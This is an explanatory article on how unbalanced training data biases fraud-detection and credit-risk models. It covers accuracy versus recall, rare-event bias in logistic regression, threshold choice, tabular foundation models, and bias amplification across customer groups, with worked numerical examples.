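# Unbalanced training data in fraud detection and risk models: how it biases them and makes them miss fraud

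## Fraud and risk models and the data they learn from

A fraud model is a computer program that estimates how likely a payment, account application or other request is to be fraudulent. A credit-risk model estimates how likely a borrower is to default on (fail to repay) a loan. Banks, online shops and lenders use these estimates to decide which cases to accept, refuse or pass to a human investigator. The most familiar example is the consumer credit score. According to *What is a credit score?* by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, companies calculate the score from a person's credit reports and use it to decide on mortgages, credit cards and car loans, and to set interest rates and credit limits.

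Engineers build fraud and risk models from past cases, such as fraudulent applications for online bank accounts. In this kind of fraud, someone opens an account under a stolen or invented identity, then spends the whole credit line or uses the account to receive illicit payments. The bank bears the loss because it cannot trace who was behind the application. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, released a public dataset on this kind of fraud in *Turning the Tables* (2022). Each row describes one application through thirty features, including the applicant's employment status, whether the phone number is valid, and how often applications come from the same postcode. Each row is also labelled as fraud or not fraud. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those labels as closely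 as it can.

Developers then test the model on cases it has not seen. In fraud detection, these should also be later than the training cases, since fraudsters change their methods. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, another Feedzai paper, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained models on the first six months of a large European bank's applications and tested them on the last two.

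A trained model gives each new case a score, and the business chooses a threshold above which it flags the case. *Transaction risk prevention*, documentation from the payment company Stripe, describes one such system. Its model scores each payment from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those that score 65 to 74, which it treats as elevated risk, though some shops can queue these for a person to check. When a shop marks a payment as fraudulent, Stripe uses that label to train the model further. A bank gets no such feedback about applicants it turned away, so its labels cover only some of its cases. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

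Moving the threshold changes the decisions without changing the model, and the scores only need to rank the cases correctly. Calculations that weigh the chance of fraud against money also need the scores to be calibrated, so that about 2% of the cases scored at 2% turn out to be fraud.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Once a threshold is set, every case has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a fraud the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a fraud it misses. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a legitimate case the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is a legitimate case it does not flag. "Positive" means only that the model flagged the case. In credit scoring, the model predicts defaults instead of fraud, so a false negative is a loan to someone who does not repay.

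In the account-opening case, a false positive is an honest person whom the bank refuses an account, and a false negative is a fraudster who gets one. The two mistakes have different victims and consequences, so no single number can represent both.

*Threshold-based metrics*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB), illustrates the usual rates with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. A model scores the two frauds at 0.9 and 0.35. Two legitimate payments score 0.45 and 0.4, higher than the second fraud, and the other six score 0.2 or less.

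| Rate | Formula | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. Both are calculated only from the frauds. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, so it depends on both groups. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches the second fraud but adds two false alarms, so recall doubles and precision halves.

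Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly fraud, or (TP + FN) divided by all cases. Here it is 20% in every column because it depends on the payments, not on the model's predictions.

In the bottom row of the table, accuracy is 80% both at a threshold of 1, where the model flags nothing and is useless, and at 0.3, where it catches every fraud. Accuracy is much more misleading with real data.

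### How rare fraud is, and why accuracy misleads

According to *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), the most widely used card fraud dataset is one released by ULB's machine learning group. It contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015, *creditcard*). The group collected the data with the payment company Worldline and could not publish the original fields for confidentiality reasons. The file instead has 28 columns of principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original fields, with the weights withheld. Only the time and amount of each payment are readable.

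The card data contain no information about who the customers were, so researchers cannot use them to study fairness between groups, as Jesus and colleagues point out. High scores on the data are also suspect. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, cites a demonstration in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) that a minimal neural network reaches 99.9% recall on card fraud if its developers let information from the test cases leak into the training. Musayev also ran the same careful protocol on the card data and on 45 other classification tasks. For one common type of model, the card data and the other tasks led to opposite conclusions about where to put the threshold. The dataset is still a fair illustration of how rare fraud can be, but it is a weak basis for general advice.

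Fraud is less rare in some other datasets. The European bank that Pombal and colleagues studied received more than 500,000 online account applications in eight months, and about 1% were fraudulent. In the data behind the public account-opening collection, the monthly rate ranged from 0.85% to 1.5%. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a rate of 3.5% for a dataset of real online card purchases.

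Published fraud rates often measure the share of money involved in fraud, not the share of cases. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at around 0.002% of the total value of transactions in 2024, or €4.2 billion. That figure is not the prevalence of fraud, and the two measures can differ widely. In the test portion of a simulated card dataset that the 2026 class-weighting paper also uses, frauds make up 0.39% of the payments and about 2.9% of the dollars.

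Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is this rare, because a model that never flags anything is wrong only about the frauds. On the ULB card data, such a model would be right 284,315 times out of 284,807, an accuracy of 99.83%. It would score almost 99% on the European bank's applications and 96.5% on the online purchases, but its recall would be zero on all three datasets.

Suppose a detector catches 400 of the 492 card frauds and raises 600 false alarms. Many fraud teams would be glad to have it, since it catches about four frauds in five and two in five of its flags are correct. But the 92 missed frauds and 600 false alarms add up to 692 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.76%, lower than that of the model that flags nothing.

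The do-nothing model makes one mistake per fraud, TP + FN in all, while a real detector makes FN + FP mistakes. The detector is therefore more accurate only if FP is smaller than TP, meaning that more than half of its flags are right. In the ten-payment example, exactly half were right at the threshold of 0.3, so the two models tied at 80%. Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad, which few banks would accept. Pombal and colleagues dropped accuracy for this reason and instead report each model's recall at a false positive rate of 5%, a limit that came from the business.

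### Class imbalance and group imbalance

Because fraud is rare, the data have class imbalance, meaning that one of the two outcomes is far rarer than the other. Customer data usually also have group imbalance, in which some groups of customers, by age, sex, income or region, have far fewer records or far fewer recorded frauds than others.

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) defines a ratio for each. The imbalance ratio is the number of positive cases divided by the number of all cases, which for fraud is its prevalence. The group ratio is the number of cases in the group of interest divided by the number of all cases. Either ratio can change while the other stays the same. The paper also splits the four outcomes by group, which gives eight counts for a model, four per group. Every rate in the table above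 can therefore be calculated for each group as well as overall.

A small group can account for a disproportionate share of fraud. In the original bank data behind the public account-opening collection, applicants over 50 made up roughly 20% of the total. About 2% of their applications were fraudulent, compared with 1% among younger applicants, so they accounted for about a third of the frauds. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older customers because banks give them larger credit lines. Pombal and colleagues treat differences in group size separately from differences in fraud prevalence because a model may react differently to each.

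As a simplified example, a bank receives 100,000 online account applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its customers fall into two groups.

| | Applications | Frauds | Legitimate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90,000 | 900 | 89,100 | 1% |
| Group B | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

The imbalance ratio is 0.01 and the group ratio, taking B as the group of interest, is 0.1. Prevalence is the same in both groups, so it cannot be the reason if a model later makes more mistakes about one of them. The numbers are invented but plausible. One of the six datasets in the public account-opening collection has a 90/10 group split and a fraud rate of 1.1% in each group. Unlike a real bank, the invented bank knows whether each application was fraudulent, including those it refused.

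### Two meanings of "bias"

People who work on rare outcomes and people who work on fairness mean different things when they call a model "biased". Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort 6,520 research articles on AI and bias by topic. In one cluster of articles, bias is a property of unbalanced datasets, and developers have to allow for it when they train a classifier. In another, it means discrimination against people. Elsewhere, it is a setting that engineers adjust to improve a model, rather than a fault.

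Two of these senses matter for fraud models. Majority-class bias is a model's tendency to predict the common outcome more often than it occurs. In *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026) describe this bias in algorithms trained on very uneven classes, which prioritize the majority class and detect the minority poorly. Fraud detection is one of their examples. Group bias means that a model's error rates differ between groups of customers.

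In *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022) call majority-class bias and group bias "two sides of the same coin". They argue that groups with few records resemble classes with few records, so developers should balance both at once. This claim about causes and remedies needs evidence, and whatever the causes, a model can show either bias without the other. At the invented bank, a model that never flags anything predicts "legitimate" for all 100,000 applications when only 99,000 are legitimate, which is as much majority-class bias as a model can have. It has no group bias, because it misses all 900 frauds in group A and all 100 in group B, giving both groups a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. Another model might flag exactly 1,000 applications, as many as there are frauds, and so have no majority-class bias. It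 could still catch most of the frauds in group A and miss nearly all of those in group B.

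## Why a model misses fraud when fraud is rare

Most machine-learning software flags a case when the model gives it a probability of fraud above 50%. This threshold minimizes the total number of errors, counting a missed fraud and a false alarm as one error each, because it flags a case only when fraud is more likely than not. When fraud is rare, hardly any case exceeds 50%, so a model can miss most of the fraud even if its probabilities are accurate.

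Suppose the invented bank's model gives each of its 100,000 applications a score. The scores of the 99,000 legitimate applications follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the 1,000 frauds follow the same curve, but with an average of 2. The score is useful because a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate application 92% of the time.

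At a score of x, the fraud curve is e^(2x − 2) times as high as the legitimate curve. But the bank has 99 legitimate applications for every fraud, so an application is more likely to be fraud than not only where e^(2x − 2) is larger than 99, which means a score above about 3.30. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, a much-used paper on predicting wars and other rare events, give the general formula for two such curves:

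threshold = (average of legitimate + average of fraud) / 2 + ln((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) / (average of fraud − average of legitimate)

If half of all applications were fraudulent, the second term would be zero and the threshold would be 1, midway between the two averages. When 1% are fraudulent, the second term raises the threshold by 2.30, to 3.30, well above the score of an average fraud.

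The rule with the fewest errors therefore flags only 145 of the 100,000 applications, although 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches about 97 of the frauds and raises about 48 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99.05%, compared with 99% for a model that never flags anything. An average fraud, with a score of 2, gets a 6.9% probability of being fraudulent. That probability is correct, since about 93 of every 100 applications with that score are honest.

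How much fraud the rule misses depends on how well the score separates the two classes. The table shows the same calculation with the classes' average scores one to four standard deviations apart.

| Distance between averages | Chance that a fraud outscores a legitimate case | Best threshold | Frauds caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 5.10 | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
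| 2 | 92% | 3.30 | 97 | 48 | 99.05% |
| 3 | 98% | 3.03 | 487 | 120 | 99.37% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 3.15 | 803 | 81 | 99.72% |

The second column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 50% is no better than chance. The first row is realistic for lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and the best averaged an AUC of 76.4%. If that method's scores followed bell curves like these and 1% of borrowers defaulted, the rule with the fewest errors would flag practically nobody.

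### The bias of the best possible classifier

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out this effect for any number of features. They define bias amplification as the share of cases a model assigns to a class minus that class's true share. They then asked how large it is for the classifier that makes the fewest errors possible, assuming that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes and that the features are independent within each class. The answer is

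B = 1 − p − (1 − p) · Φ(β + D/2) − p · Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here p is the share of the majority class, D is the distance between the two classes' averages over all features, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The shortfall in flags is the true share of the rare class minus the shares of the two kinds of case the classifier assigns to it, which are rare cases it gets right and common cases it gets wrong.

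At the invented bank, p is 0.99 and D is 2, so β is −2.30. The frauds caught make up 0.097% of all applications and the false alarms 0.048%, so B is about 0.855 percentage points. The largest possible B at this prevalence is 1 point, for a model that never flags anything, so even the best classifier is close to ignoring fraud altogether.

The bias disappears when the classes are equally common and grows quickly as their averages get closer. With three quarters of cases in the majority class and a distance of only half a standard deviation between the averages, the best classifier predicts the majority class almost every time. Leino and colleagues found the same pattern in four real datasets, though none has an outcome nearly as rare as fraud. In a dataset on drug consumption, with a 78% majority and a distance of 0.86, a simple classifier predicted the majority class 12 percentage points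 too often. In one on banknotes, with a 56% majority and a distance of 1.87, it did so 4 points too often.

Accuracy counts missed fraud and false alarms equally. A bank that weighs these errors differently therefore need not accept a model's bias toward predicting "not fraud", even though some researchers call the bias unavoidable because any attempt to remove it makes the classifier less accurate.

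### The case against blaming imbalance

Researchers who build medical risk models go further, concluding from the same arithmetic that rare outcomes do not harm a probability model and that the damage comes from the 50% threshold.

Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine and credit scoring, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Training doesn't count errors. For each case, it gives the model a larger penalty when the model gave a lower probability to what actually happened, and the average penalty is smallest when the probabilities are right. Missed frauds and false alarms are counted equally only afterwards, when someone classifies cases with a 50% cutoff.

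Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated patients in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained logistic regression on 2,500 or 5,000 patients, of whom 30%, 10% or 1% had the disease. They repeated each set-up 2,000 times. When 1% had the disease, the models' probabilities were about right on average, but their median recall at a 50% threshold was 0%. The predictors had an AUC of about 75%, close to the first row of the table above, where the best rule also has a recall of 0%.

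The same researchers built a model of ovarian cancer using data from real patients, about a fifth of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 50% threshold, logistic regression caught 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours. When they lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, it caught about 70% of the cancers and cleared about 75% of the benign tumours. They conclude that imbalance "is not a problem in itself".

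Lowering the threshold helps the invented bank just as much. If it flags every application that scores above 1.64, it catches 639 frauds instead of 97, but it also flags 4,950 legitimate applications, or 5% of them. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for separating prediction from decision in this way. With unlimited data and a correct probability model, a decision-maker loses nothing by fitting the model first and then choosing a threshold to suit the stakes, whatever they are. The proof fails if the model has the wrong form, and choosing the model and threshold together then sometimes gives better decisions.

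In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on ten clinical datasets in which between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases had the outcome. They checked how accurate the predicted probabilities were using measures including the calibration slope, which is 1 when the probabilities are spread out as much as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme. Of 15 models trained on the original, unbalanced data, 12 had slopes between 0.87 and 1.19 and average probabilities fairly close to the actual rate of the outcome. These included boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.

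One of the three exceptions came from the dataset with the rarest outcome, dangerously low blood sugar in intensive care. A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown separately, had a slope of only 0.11 there, and its probabilities were generally too high. A shortage of cases cannot explain this, because the data contain more than 60,000 readings of low blood sugar. So imbalance does not usually spoil a model's probabilities, but a builder still has to check them.

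This view fully explains the 903 frauds that the best rule misses at the invented bank, where the model's probabilities are correct by construction. It explains much less about a bank that has seen only a handful of frauds. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' hardest scenario had about 25 diseased patients in the training data, and they avoided smaller datasets because the calculations might break down.

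### Few frauds, whatever their share

If one per cent of applications are fraudulent, a dataset of 500 contains five frauds and one of 100,000 contains a thousand. The imbalance is the same in both, but a model learns much less from five frauds than from a thousand.

In the one-score example, the threshold of 3.30 depends on the average score of fraud, which a bank has to estimate. With five frauds, the estimate has a standard error of 0.45. If it is too low by that amount, the bank would set its threshold at 3.74 and catch 41 frauds in every 1,000. If it is too high by the same amount, the threshold would be 3.10 and the bank would catch 135. With a thousand frauds to estimate from, errors of one standard error would change the number caught only to 94 or 101. Underestimating the average raises the threshold more than overestimating it lowers it, because the distance between the average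 scores of fraud and legitimate cases is in the denominator of the threshold formula. As King and Zeng show, the estimated threshold is therefore too high on average, so the model misses more fraud than it would with the correct threshold.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved the general result for logistic regression. As the data grow, the uncertainty in the model's weights shrinks in proportion to the number of rare events, not the total number of cases. Each case adds information about the weights in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its probability of being fraud, so cases near 50% add the most. At the invented bank, this product is 0.065 for an average fraud and 0.0014 for an average legitimate application, so the fraud counts about 47 times as much. King and Zeng's data covered 303,814 pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war,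 and they found that researchers could drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs with little effect on the conclusions.

Training can fail outright when there are very few events. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports that in a simulation with three features and 1% events, logistic regression on 100 cases was often unstable because many samples contained no events. (At that prevalence, a sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none.) The results became more stable as the number of events rose, even though the prevalence stayed at 1%.

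*When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that a model needs 10 to 20 events (here, frauds) for each variable, and up to 50 if the modeller also uses the data to choose the variables. It adds that total sample size and prevalence matter too. By the basic rule, a model with the thirty features of the public account-opening data needs 300 to 600 frauds. The invented bank has enough overall, but the 100 frauds in group B would support a separate model with ten features at most.

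#### Probabilities that come out too low

King and Zeng also found that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. Their intuition, applied to fraud, is that a bank with thousands of legitimate cases can estimate well how high their scores go, but the lowest score among five frauds is nearly always higher than the lowest score fraud can have. The model therefore treats fraud as confined to higher scores than it really is.

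For a simple model in which only the constant is unknown, they derived the approximate error in that constant:

error ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

Here n is the number of cases and π is now the share of them that are events. When events are rare, the numerator is close to −0.5 and the denominator is close to the number of events, so the error is roughly −1 divided by twice the number of events. With five frauds, the error is −0.1, which lowers the odds of fraud by about 10% and turns a true probability of 1% into 0.9%. With 1,000 frauds, the odds are only 0.05% too low.

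The bias can be much larger for individual cases than this average suggests. King and Zeng compared ordinary logistic regression with their corrected estimates on simulated data in which 1.1% of observations were events. In the cases where the two differed most, the gap was about 4 percentage points in samples of 500 and 2 points in samples of 2,000. They concluded that a sample of any size can have this bias if events are rare enough, and they expected it to be larger in models with more parameters.

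Statistical Horizons' *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* suggests always using a penalised form of logistic regression, because it takes almost no extra computing time. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) found a drawback in the best-known penalised method, devised by the statistician David Firth. Ordinary logistic regression always reproduces the overall event rate of its training data, but a correction that raises the probabilities of rare events pushes the average prediction above that rate. In the paper's simulations, King and Zeng's preferred estimator distorted this average twice as much as Firth's did. For a bank with hundreds of frauds and a few dozen features, the bias in ordinary logistic regression is small enough that neither correction would change many decisions.

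#### Rare kinds of fraud

A bank with many frauds overall may still have very few of a particular kind. If 970 of the example bank's 1,000 frauds used stolen identities and 30 used made-up ones, a model that caught 80% of the first kind and none of the second would still have an overall recall of 77.6%.

Machine-learning researchers call such clusters small disjuncts. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) reviews early findings that learning algorithms tend to favour large clusters, and either miss the small ones or memorise their few examples without learning what they have in common. It also reports that errors were more concentrated in the small clusters when the classes were unbalanced. The usual performance measures can hide the problem because they may favour the larger subtypes within the rare class, as *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced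 Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) notes.

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same problem in biology. It tested three large pretrained models that identify cell types, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Two cell types had only three training examples each, and every model scored near zero on them, whichever method the researchers used to give rare types more weight. Two much simpler methods scored exactly zero on them. Some other rare types scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 1, depending on the weighting and on chance differences between training runs. Cell types are only loosely comparable to fraud, but any model that learns from labels alone probably can't detect a fraud type with three known cases.

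#### Weak features that favour the majority

Leino and colleagues found another way in which too little data produces majority-class bias, and it occurs even when the classes are equally common. Many models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training penalty. With too little data, this method gives too much weight to weak features, which differ only slightly between the classes. If the weak features pointed equally towards both classes, the errors would largely balance out. But in data with many features and one common class, more of them often point towards the common class, so the exaggerated weights add up.

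In artificial data with equal classes, where the best classifier had no bias, logistic regression trained by gradient descent over-predicted the class that most weak features favoured. The bias shrank as the training data grew from 100 to 1,000 cases. It also appeared in a real dataset on prostate cancer, where 51% of cases were in the larger class but the model assigned about 98% to it and was 53% accurate. Removing the weak features cut this excess from 47 percentage points to 10 and raised accuracy to 90%.

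That dataset is an extreme case, and a fraud model with thirty features and hundreds of thousands of rows is unlikely to be affected much. The risk is greater for a team that derives hundreds of features from a few dozen known frauds.

### Boosted trees and foundation models when defaults are very rare

Boosted trees have long been the strongest method for data in tables. In the past year or two, tabular foundation models have begun to overtake them. Developers train these neural networks in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A user then gives the network a table of labelled cases along with the new ones, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, foundation models are now the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

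Baesens and colleagues tested how well both kinds of model perform as defaults become rarer. They deleted defaulters from six loan datasets in steps, lowering the default rate from 15% to 0.25%. The table gives the average AUC at those two rates.

| Default rate | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 (another foundation model) | CatBoost (boosted trees) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
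| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Every method ranked borrowers less well at the lower default rate. CatBoost's ranking worsened the most and ended up slightly below that of logistic regression, which had been the weakest method at the higher rate. Baesens and colleagues suggest that boosted trees do worse because they have to split an ever smaller set of defaulters into groups, while a foundation model can use patterns from its earlier training.

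Moving the threshold cannot recover this loss in AUC, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. This suggests that the threshold does not cause all the damage, but it does not show that imbalance itself is to blame, because deleting defaulters lowers their number as well as their share. One of the datasets, on Taiwanese credit cards, has 30,000 borrowers, 22% of whom defaulted. Reducing the default rate to 0.25% would leave only about 60 defaulters for training and testing combined.

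A second experiment by the same researchers helps separate the two causes. They shrank whole datasets, keeping the share of defaults roughly the same. As the number of borrowers fell from 30,000 to 750, TabPFN-3's average AUC dropped from 0.763 to 0.700 and CatBoost's from 0.754 to 0.677. These drops are about as large as those in the first experiment. This fits Wang's result, although the two experiments used different sets of loans.

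The type of model also matters. On the European card data, which contains 492 frauds, Musayev found that a random forest reached an F1 of 0.861 at the 50% threshold, and changing the threshold did not improve it. Card fraud is evidently distinct enough from normal payments to resemble the cases in the last rows of the first table. Boosted trees with standard settings reached an F1 of only 0.589 on the same payments, and a better threshold raised it by just 0.057. Their AUC was 0.791, against 0.973 for both the random forest and logistic regression. Both tree methods learned from the same frauds in the same proportion, so the boosted trees' poor result came from the method and its settings.

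Results from Musayev's 45 other tasks suggest that scarcity also makes the threshold harder to choose. Tuning it helped most when there were between 15 and 40 common cases for each rare one, and less than half as much when there were more than 100. Musayev thinks the benefit probably shrinks because the data set aside for tuning contain too few rare cases to show where the threshold should be.

Foundation models can underestimate the probability of default, which matters when a lender uses a fixed threshold. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets in Baesens and colleagues' main comparison, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was almost exactly right, and CatBoost tended to overestimate. A lender that only ranks applicants would not be affected, but one that refuses everyone above a set probability of default would accept more defaulters than it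 intended. Lenders can usually correct this by recalibrating the probabilities against known outcomes. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether that still works when there are only a few defaults to recalibrate with.

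## How unequal data about customer groups leads to unequal errors

Suppose the invented bank's score now works less well for group B, which contains 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants. In group A, frauds still score two standard deviations higher than legitimate applications on average. In group B, they score only one standard deviation higher, perhaps because its applicants have shorter banking histories and the model has less data about them. The fraud rate is still 1% in both groups, and the model's probabilities are still correct within each group.

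At the usual 50% threshold, the model catches 87 of the 900 frauds in group A and none of the 100 in group B. That threshold corresponds to a score of 3.30 in group A but 5.10 in group B, which practically no application reaches. Across the whole bank, the number of frauds caught falls from 97 to 87. A team that watched only this total might attribute the drop to chance and never notice that the model no longer catches any fraud in group B.

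Lowering the threshold to about 2% (odds of one fraud to 50 legitimate applications) helps in both groups, but not equally.

| At a threshold of about 2% | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 670 of 900 (74%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |
| Legitimate applications flagged | 8,008 of 89,100 (9.0%) | 1,172 of 9,900 (11.8%) |
| Precision | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Share of all applications flagged | 9.6% | 12.1% |

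The bank now misses more of the fraud in group B and rejects more of the group's honest applicants. In group A, an honest applicant's score is usually good evidence of honesty and lowers the probability of fraud well below the 1% average. The same score is weaker evidence in group B, so the probabilities stay closer to 1%. As a result, more honest applicants in group B end up above the 2% cutoff, and fewer fraudsters do.

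The number of extra false alarms depends on how weak the features are. If the two averages in group B were only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the model would flag only about 0.2% of the group's honest applicants and about 0.5% of its frauds at the 2% threshold. Recall, by contrast, falls steadily as the features get weaker, as long as the threshold is higher than the fraud rate.

### How researchers measure bias amplification

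In the example, the two groups have the same fraud rate, but the model treats them differently. Researchers call such an effect bias amplification when the skew in a model's predictions is larger than the skew in its training data. Leino and colleagues used the term for classes, as the previous section described, but the older and more common use concerns groups of people.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a model amplified gender imbalances in its training data. The model was trained to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but only 16% of the people the model described as cooking in new photographs. The paper defined amplification as the increase, from training data to predictions, in the share of whichever gender did most of an activity in the training data. For cooking,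 women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 percentage points. The average was 5 points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points across those in which one gender had more than 70% of the training examples.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the 2017 measure from Zhao and colleagues can get the direction of bias wrong when one group is much larger than the other. In one of the image collections that Zhao and colleagues used, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1. Men appear in 56% of the photographs that contain an oven, so the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But men make up about 71% of the whole collection, so ovens are actually associated with women. The model predicted fewer men with ovens, which amplified the association with women, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

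The 2017 measure also combines errors in predicting gender with errors in predicting objects. Men's share of photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present. It predicted too few keyboards in photographs of men, although the higher share could suggest the opposite.

Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure each direction separately. A fraud model does not predict which group a customer belongs to, so only the effect of group on prediction matters here:

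amplification = (1 / (number of groups × number of outcomes)) × Σ [y·Δ + (1 − y)·(−Δ)]

The sum covers every combination of group and outcome. Δ is the share of the group that the model assigns to the outcome minus the share that truly has it. The switch y is 1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. For a fraud model with one outcome, the result is the average across groups of the share the model flags minus the group's fraud rate, with the sign reversed for groups with below-average fraud.

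Suppose that a fifth of a bank's applicants are over 50 and have a fraud rate of 2%, while the rest have a rate of 1%. A model flags 2.8% of the older applicants and 0.8% of the younger ones. It flags 1.2% of all applications, which equals the overall fraud rate, so it has no majority-class bias. The flag rate minus the fraud rate is +0.8 points for the older group and −0.2 for the younger one. Reversing the sign for the younger group and averaging the two gives 0.5 points of amplification.

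Some measured amplification is just majority-class bias, which changing the model's threshold can remove. In the collection with the ovens, the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of people when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the two shares matched, the 2017 measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues designed reduced it only to 0.021.

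#### What the measure leaves out

Amplification measures how much a model's predictions exaggerate patterns in the recorded data, so a model that exactly copies a skewed record scores zero. Wang and Russakovsky show this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores showed almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but the false positive rates of the two racial groups they compared differed widely at every realistic threshold.

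The measure also sets missed cases off against false alarms. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of students who are learning English, breaks amplification down into these two kinds of error. For two groups, with each error counted as a share of all cases in its group, the difference can be written as

amplification towards group 1 = (FP₁ − FP₂) + (FN₂ − FN₁)

In the scoring example, both terms count against the students learning English, who get fewer undeserved high scores and more undeserved low ones. In fraud detection, a group can have more of both errors, and the two terms then partly cancel out. At the 2% threshold, as a share of all applications, false alarms are 2.8 points higher in group B than in group A, and missed frauds are 0.3 points higher. The net difference is 2.5 points, so the extra missed fraud makes the skew look smaller.

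At the 50% threshold the skew reverses, because the model flags 0.15% of group A and nobody in group B. To know whose fraud it misses, a bank has to look at the two error rates themselves.

### Why training can widen a gap

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, ran controlled experiments on when models amplify a skew. They took standard collections of small images, sorted the images into two classes, and created two artificial groups by inverting some images and leaving the others alone. They could then set how closely group and class went together. In one setting they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. They varied or tracked six things:

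- The skew in the data. Models did not amplify when group and class were unrelated. Between that point and a nearly complete overlap, amplification mostly grew with the skew.
- Ease of recognition. Models amplified mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the class was the easier of the two, the models dampened the skew early in training.
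- Training time. Amplification was strongest early on, fell as accuracy rose, and went up slightly at the end.
- The size and flexibility of the model. Both very limited and very flexible models amplified more than those in between. The setting that gave the least amplification was not the one with the best accuracy.
- The amount of data. More data reduced amplification beyond a certain point, but models with very little data also amplified less, probably because they had not learned the real pattern at all.
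- Overconfidence. Among the larger models, those whose probabilities were too extreme tended to amplify more, though the link was weak.

The result on ease of recognition is the most worrying for fraud detection, because a customer's age may be a column in the table, while fraudsters try to hide what they do. But the experiments used neural networks to classify images into two equally artificial groups, and Hall and colleagues say their results may not carry over to other kinds of task.

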